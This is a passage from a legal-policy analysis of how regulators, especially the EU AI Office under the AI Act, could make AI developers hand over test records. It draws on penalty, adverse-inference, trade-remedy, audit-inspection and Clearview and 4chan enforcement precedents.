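The Commission's best-known use of daily penalties was against Microsoft. In 2004 it ordered the company to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their software work with Windows. In July 2006 it imposed a penalty of €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days, because the documentation was still incomplete and inaccurate. Microsoft complied fully only in October 2007. By then it had incurred a second penalty over the prices it charged for the information, which the General Court later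 set at €860 million. Daily penalties can therefore make a foreign company hand over technical records, but Microsoft had a huge European business and still took more than three years to comply.

Those penalties enforced a final decision, but the Commission can also use them during an investigation. In 2017 it threatened the American chipmaker Qualcomm with €580,000 a day if it did not answer a request for information, and the EU courts rejected Qualcomm's challenge to the request.

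The AI Office does not appear to have the power to impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions these payments once, in a sentence about how to set the amount, and the European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 mention them when setting time limits, but neither text gives the Commission the power to impose them. The Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, so a passing mention is unlikely to be enough.

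The July amendments created daily penalties for AI systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* caps them at 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover and lets the AI Office use them to enforce information requests made by decision. The office could therefore fine OpenAI daily for withholding records about ChatGPT as a product, but not for withholding the training log of the model underneath it. For models, the nearest substitute would be to send a new request after each refusal and fine the developer again. That would be slow, and the developer would probably challenge it as double punishment.

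### When hiding a breach is cheaper

The maximum penalties for a company with a turnover of €10 billion are as follows:

| Conduct | EU antitrust | AI Act: models | AI Act: systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing information ordered by decision | €100m | €300m | €300m |
| Sending false information | €100m | €300m | €100m |
| Each further day of refusal | About €1.4m | None | About €1.4m |
| The breach itself | €1bn | €300m | €300m, or €700m for a banned practice |

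Under the rules on systems, a company that ignores a binding request risks three times as much as one that answers with a lie, so a dishonest company would do better to lie than to not answer.

Whether a company saves money by refusing to hand over records depends on what they would prove and how likely the regulator is to prove it without them. Let *R* be the penalty for refusing, *B* the total cost to the company if its breach comes out, and *q* the chance that the regulator proves the breach without the records. Handing over the records costs a guilty company *B*, while refusing costs it *R* + *qB* on average, so it saves money by refusing if *R* is less than (1 − *q*)*B*.

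In an antitrust case where *B* is the full €1 billion fine and *q* is 30 per cent, refusal costs €400 million on average if the only penalty for it is €100 million, so refusing is the better choice. Daily penalties make refusal the more expensive choice only after about 438 days.

Under the AI Act's rules on models, the fines for refusal (*R*) and for the breach (*B*) are both €300 million if the Commission imposes the maximum each time, so refusal never saves money. This assumes that the Commission can fine the developer separately for the refusal and the breach, which Article 101 does not make clear. It also assumes maximum fines, which the antitrust record does not support. If the Commission fined the refusal at only €50 million, hiding the breach would cost €140 million on average, less than the €300 million fine for the breach itself.

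A developer could also lose more than the fines. Suppose the records would lead the Commission to restrict the model, costing the developer €500 million in sales. *B* is then €800 million, and even with the maximum fine for refusing, a guilty developer would expect to lose less by withholding the records unless it thinks the regulator has at least a 62.5 per cent chance of proving the breach without them. Developers therefore have a stronger incentive to hide more alarming test results, so a regulator needs a way to make the missing evidence count against the developer.

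### Adverse inferences

An adverse inference is a finding that withheld evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. Under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, American federal courts can go further and treat a fact as proved if a party disobeys an order to produce evidence about it.

The Supreme Court upheld this sanction against foreign companies in *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982). Foreign insurers argued that a Pennsylvania court had no jurisdiction over them, then repeatedly failed to produce the documents that would have shown how much business they did there. After warning them, the trial judge treated jurisdiction as established. The justices reasoned that refusing to produce evidence relevant to a defence amounts to admitting that the defence has no merit. An offshore developer that denied having American customers and withheld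 its sales records could lose its challenge to jurisdiction the same way.

A court can also draw a weaker form of the inference when a company cannot produce the evidence. In the Swiss holding company's case, the Supreme Court restored the lawsuit but said the trial court might still draw unfavourable conclusions about particular events from the absence of the bank records. But since 2015, a federal court has been able to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive its opponent of it. A developer whose system deletes chat messages every 90 days would usually avoid the presumption, unless it left the deletion running after a regulator's first letter in order to destroy evidence.

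EU antitrust law has no equivalent rule, and the Commission must prove an infringement. But cartel evidence is usually fragmentary, and the EU courts let the Commission infer an agreement from several pieces that together have no other plausible explanation. In an AI case, the pieces might be a billing record showing that a test took place, an email calling the result "bad" and a release date brought forward by a week. The refusal would add little by itself, but the developer would have no document to support an innocent explanation.

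### Deciding on the facts available

Trade authorities have a more systematic method. When a government subsidises its exporters, the EU may charge an extra import duty to offset the benefit. The evidence is often in the files of foreign state-owned banks, which the Commission cannot inspect without consent. Article 28 of the EU's anti-subsidy regulation therefore allows the Commission to decide on the "facts available" if a party withholds necessary information or significantly impedes the investigation. That party may end up worse off than if it had cooperated.

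In cases about Chinese steel and tyres in 2017 and 2018, the Commission wanted to know whether banks had lent to manufacturers on normal commercial terms. It asked for the banks' assessments of each borrower's credit risk but received little information about individual loans. It concluded from other evidence, including Chinese industrial plans and the companies' accounts, that the banks had not priced the risk properly. To calculate the benefit, it treated the borrowers as if they had a credit rating just below investment grade and estimated what a commercial lender would have charged them. If a company paid 4 per cent on a €1 billion loan and the estimated market rate was 7 per cent, the subsidy was €30 million a year.

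Withholding evidence can be expensive under this system. When the EU imposed duties on Chinese electric cars in October 2024, most manufacturers that had cooperated but were not examined individually faced a rate of 20.7 per cent, while those that had not cooperated faced 35.3 per cent. The difference gives exporters a reason to disclose their records without anyone having to collect a fine, because the importer must pay the duty before the cars enter the market.

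The World Trade Organization limits the method through its rules. Its Appellate Body held in 2014, in a case between India and the United States, that investigators must look for a reasonable replacement for the missing information and may not choose facts to punish. The method also raises a question of fairness, since a manufacturer may pay a higher duty because its bank refused to release files. An AI developer could make the same complaint if a government ministry forbade it to disclose evidence.

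Article 16 of the Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR) lets the Commission decide on the facts available if a company or a foreign government withholds information, gives false answers or obstructs an inspection. If a company does not supply what the Commission needs to judge whether a payment benefited it, the Commission may treat the company as having benefited. If Nuctech withholds records of its loans, the Commission could therefore treat the loans as having benefited it, as well as fine it. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet based a final decision on this rule.

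### Could a regulator presume that a model is unsafe?

Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's procedural rules contain a facts-available rule for models. The Commission would have to prove a breach before imposing a fine. The EU courts apply the presumption of innocence to antitrust fines, and would probably apply it to AI Act fines too.

The developer also has a right to reply. The European Commission must send it preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to respond in writing, and normally let its outside lawyers and experts see the unredacted file. But the Commission may disregard evidence submitted after the deadline, so a developer that holds back a reassuring report may lose the chance to use it. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete or misleading information.

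The Commission can establish some breaches without relying on a presumption. If a developer produces none of the compulsory documentation, the Commission could find that it broke its duty to document without deciding whether the model is dangerous. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, seems to have taken a similar approach with the American message board 4chan. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) reports that the regulator first penalised the site for not handing over its assessment of the risk from illegal content. Five months later, it found that 4chan had failed to carry out a suitable assessment.

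Under the AI Act, a developer that disputes the presumption of systemic risk must provide evidence against it. But the presumption only subjects the model to stricter duties, and the Commission must first establish how much computation the developer used.

A general presumption that withheld evidence indicates danger would be harder to defend. EU courts accept rebuttable presumptions in antitrust cases, for example that a parent company controls the conduct of a subsidiary it wholly owns, which is nearly always true. It is less clear that a withheld test report usually indicates danger, because a developer may also withhold one to protect a trade secret or obey its own government.

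The argument for a presumption is much stronger when the consequence is loss of market access rather than a fine. A pharmaceutical company that will not show its trial data does not get its medicine approved, even if the regulator cannot prove the medicine is harmful. An anti-subsidy duty is also meant to correct a price, not to punish. Legislators could write a similar rule for AI, under which a developer that withheld the results of testing its model for biological weapons risks could not offer the model until it produced them or let the regulator repeat the test. The presumption should cover only what the missing record would have shown, so withholding those results should not lead the regulator to presume anything about the model's hacking ability.

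### How the threat of delisting opened Chinese audit files

The United States used market access to obtain evidence from China in a dispute over audit inspections. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors read an audit firm's working papers to see whether the firm really checked the accounts. China refused to allow full inspections for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state secrets, while Chinese companies kept raising money in New York.

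In 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted that staff had invented about $300 million in sales. That December the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law, requiring a ban on trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which put around 200 companies at risk of a ban.

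On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement. The PCAOB could choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview staff. Some sensitive information was for viewing only. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found serious deficiencies in seven of them. In December the board announced that it had obtained full access, and the threat of delisting receded.

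China also had an interest in keeping foreign investors after a bad year for its markets, but the timing is strong evidence that the threat mattered, because years of negotiation had produced little before the law set a deadline. However, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York exchange, so the companies whose audit papers may have been most sensitive escaped future inspections.

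A company could lose its listing even if its accounts were honest, because the missing inspection triggered the law. A similar rule would change the earlier calculation. If the developer also lost its €500 million in European sales for refusing the AI Office's request, refusal would cost it €890 million on average, including the maximum fine and the 30 per cent chance of a second one. Disclosure would cost a guilty developer €800 million and an innocent one nothing.

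### Excluding a model from the market

The AI Act has no automatic rule of this kind. The Commission can use its Article 93 powers only where "necessary and appropriate". It could argue that a model without documentation should not be on sale, but it would have to show that a milder measure would not be enough. An interim ban also requires urgency, which a missing document does not establish by itself.

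A regulator can quickly exclude a service whose developer gives an unsatisfactory answer, as Italy's data protection authority did with DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, the authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after the request, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, which limited the service but did not produce the requested information. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but its published weights remained available.

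The same authority had more success with OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order in March and restored it four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. OpenAI wanted Italian customers and could satisfy the authority by changing its product, which was an easier choice than handing over a damaging test result would have been.

A threat to exclude a model is also less credible if many people depend on it. Withdrawing a leading model would disrupt the European companies that have built products on it, and the developer knows this. An automatic deadline, as in the American law on auditors, partly solves the problem because officials do not have to decide each time whether to carry out the threat. But it prevents them from making an exception when the developer has a good excuse, and the developer's home government may retaliate.

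If the developer ignores a withdrawal order, Article 101 allows only another fine. The AI Office has stronger tools for AI systems, because the amendments published by the Council of the European Union (2026) give it the powers of a market surveillance authority. As a last resort against a serious risk, it can require internet companies to restrict access to a website. It can also recover the full cost of enforcement from a company that breaks the rules.

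### Companies with nothing to seize

National courts in the EU can enforce a Commission fine much like a civil judgment, by seizing the company's bank accounts, its property or money its customers owe it. This works only if the company has assets in the EU.

Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of photos it collected online. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) reports that European data protection authorities had fined Clearview about €100 million, none of which it had paid by April 2025. Greece tried to serve its €20 million fine through its consulate in New York, but nobody came to collect the document. The company argued that it had no office or customers in the EU and that EU law did not apply to it.

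Clearview also never appointed a representative in the EU, though data protection law required one. The AI Act relies on a similar duty. A developer willing to ignore the rest of the Act could ignore this duty too, and the fine would be just as hard to collect.

Penalties for continued refusal have not worked either. France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed an earlier order. The Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million and issued four orders backed by further penalties, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. It then put pressure on others, warning Dutch organisations not to use Clearview and investigating whether the company's directors could be personally liable.

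In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI in Austria. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that, according to noyb, the company had still not paid its EU fines. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* says Austrian law allows prosecutors to pursue managers personally. A prosecution could make it risky for them to travel to Europe, much as American indictments made travel risky for cartel executives, but the AI Act creates no offence for which managers could be prosecuted.

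The dispute between 4chan and Ofcom is closer to an AI investigation because it began with a request for a safety document. In April 2025 Ofcom asked for the site's risk assessment. It later asked for the site's worldwide revenue, which it needs to calculate the maximum fine. 4chan supplied neither. In October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. A later Ofcom response confirms that the daily penalty reached its £6,000 limit. In March 2026 Ofcom added £520,000 for breaches of the safety rules themselves, including the lack of effective age checks. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that 4chan's lawyer sent an AI-generated picture of a hamster in reply to Ofcom's renewed demand for payment.

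4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in Washington to stop the enforcement. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom has immunity as part of a foreign state (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). But after the ruling, Ofcom still had little hope of collecting. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, by 4chan's lawyer (Byrne, 2026), quotes the judge's remarks that American courts generally do not enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution and need not enforce foreign penalties. These remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they do not bind other judges. The remark about penalties matters more for AI, because it would apply to a fine for hiding a weapons test even if the request for evidence raised no free speech issue.

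Other providers besides 4chan have left Ofcom's fines unpaid. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, wrote in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers, and that only two had paid, a total of £135,000. That is less than 2 per cent of the money. Griffiths added that Ofcom's early cases mostly concerned small foreign services and that larger companies are more likely to have British assets. The figures are therefore a better guide to how a small offshore developer would behave than to how OpenAI or Google would. Byrne says that about 200 American platforms received Ofcom's orders and that only four refused, all of them his clients.

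Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site or payment companies stop serving it, but not just because the site has not paid a fine. A site can also avoid such an order by blocking British visitors itself. Four of the nine non-payers had done this and three were carrying on unchanged, according to an account of the Ofcom chief executive's evidence to MPs quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Leaving the market may protect the public, but it removes the regulator's main leverage for obtaining the company's records. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow blocking orders for non-payment alone.

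Congress may make such cases even harder. Tsai's post also quotes Byrne on two bills there, the HOMEFRONT Act and a federal GRANITE Act like the one proposed in Wyoming, which would remove foreign regulators' immunity from lawsuits over censorship orders. A request for test records would not obviously count as censorship, though a developer might argue that an order to restrict its model would.

### Weights that are already public

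A developer that earns nothing in Europe loses no revenue if the Commission orders it to withdraw its model. If it has also published the weights, the copies that others have downloaded stay in circulation.

The regulator could turn to other companies, as the Dutch authority did with Clearview's customers. It could ask hosting platforms to remove the model's files, and it could warn European businesses against building products on a model whose developer withholds its test results. Hospitals and banks would probably heed that warning, but criminals would not, and they are the main concern if the withheld results are about weapons or hacking. Pressure on customers also produces records only if the developer cares about losing those customers.

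The regulator has more leverage before publication. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the computation threshold for systemic risk, or once it knows that the model will. Training may still be under way then. The Commission could use the notification to ask for test plans and early results while the developer still wants a smooth European launch. But it may not be able to compel an answer, because the Act exempts development before a model goes on the market. A developer that plans to ignore Europe might also never send the notification.
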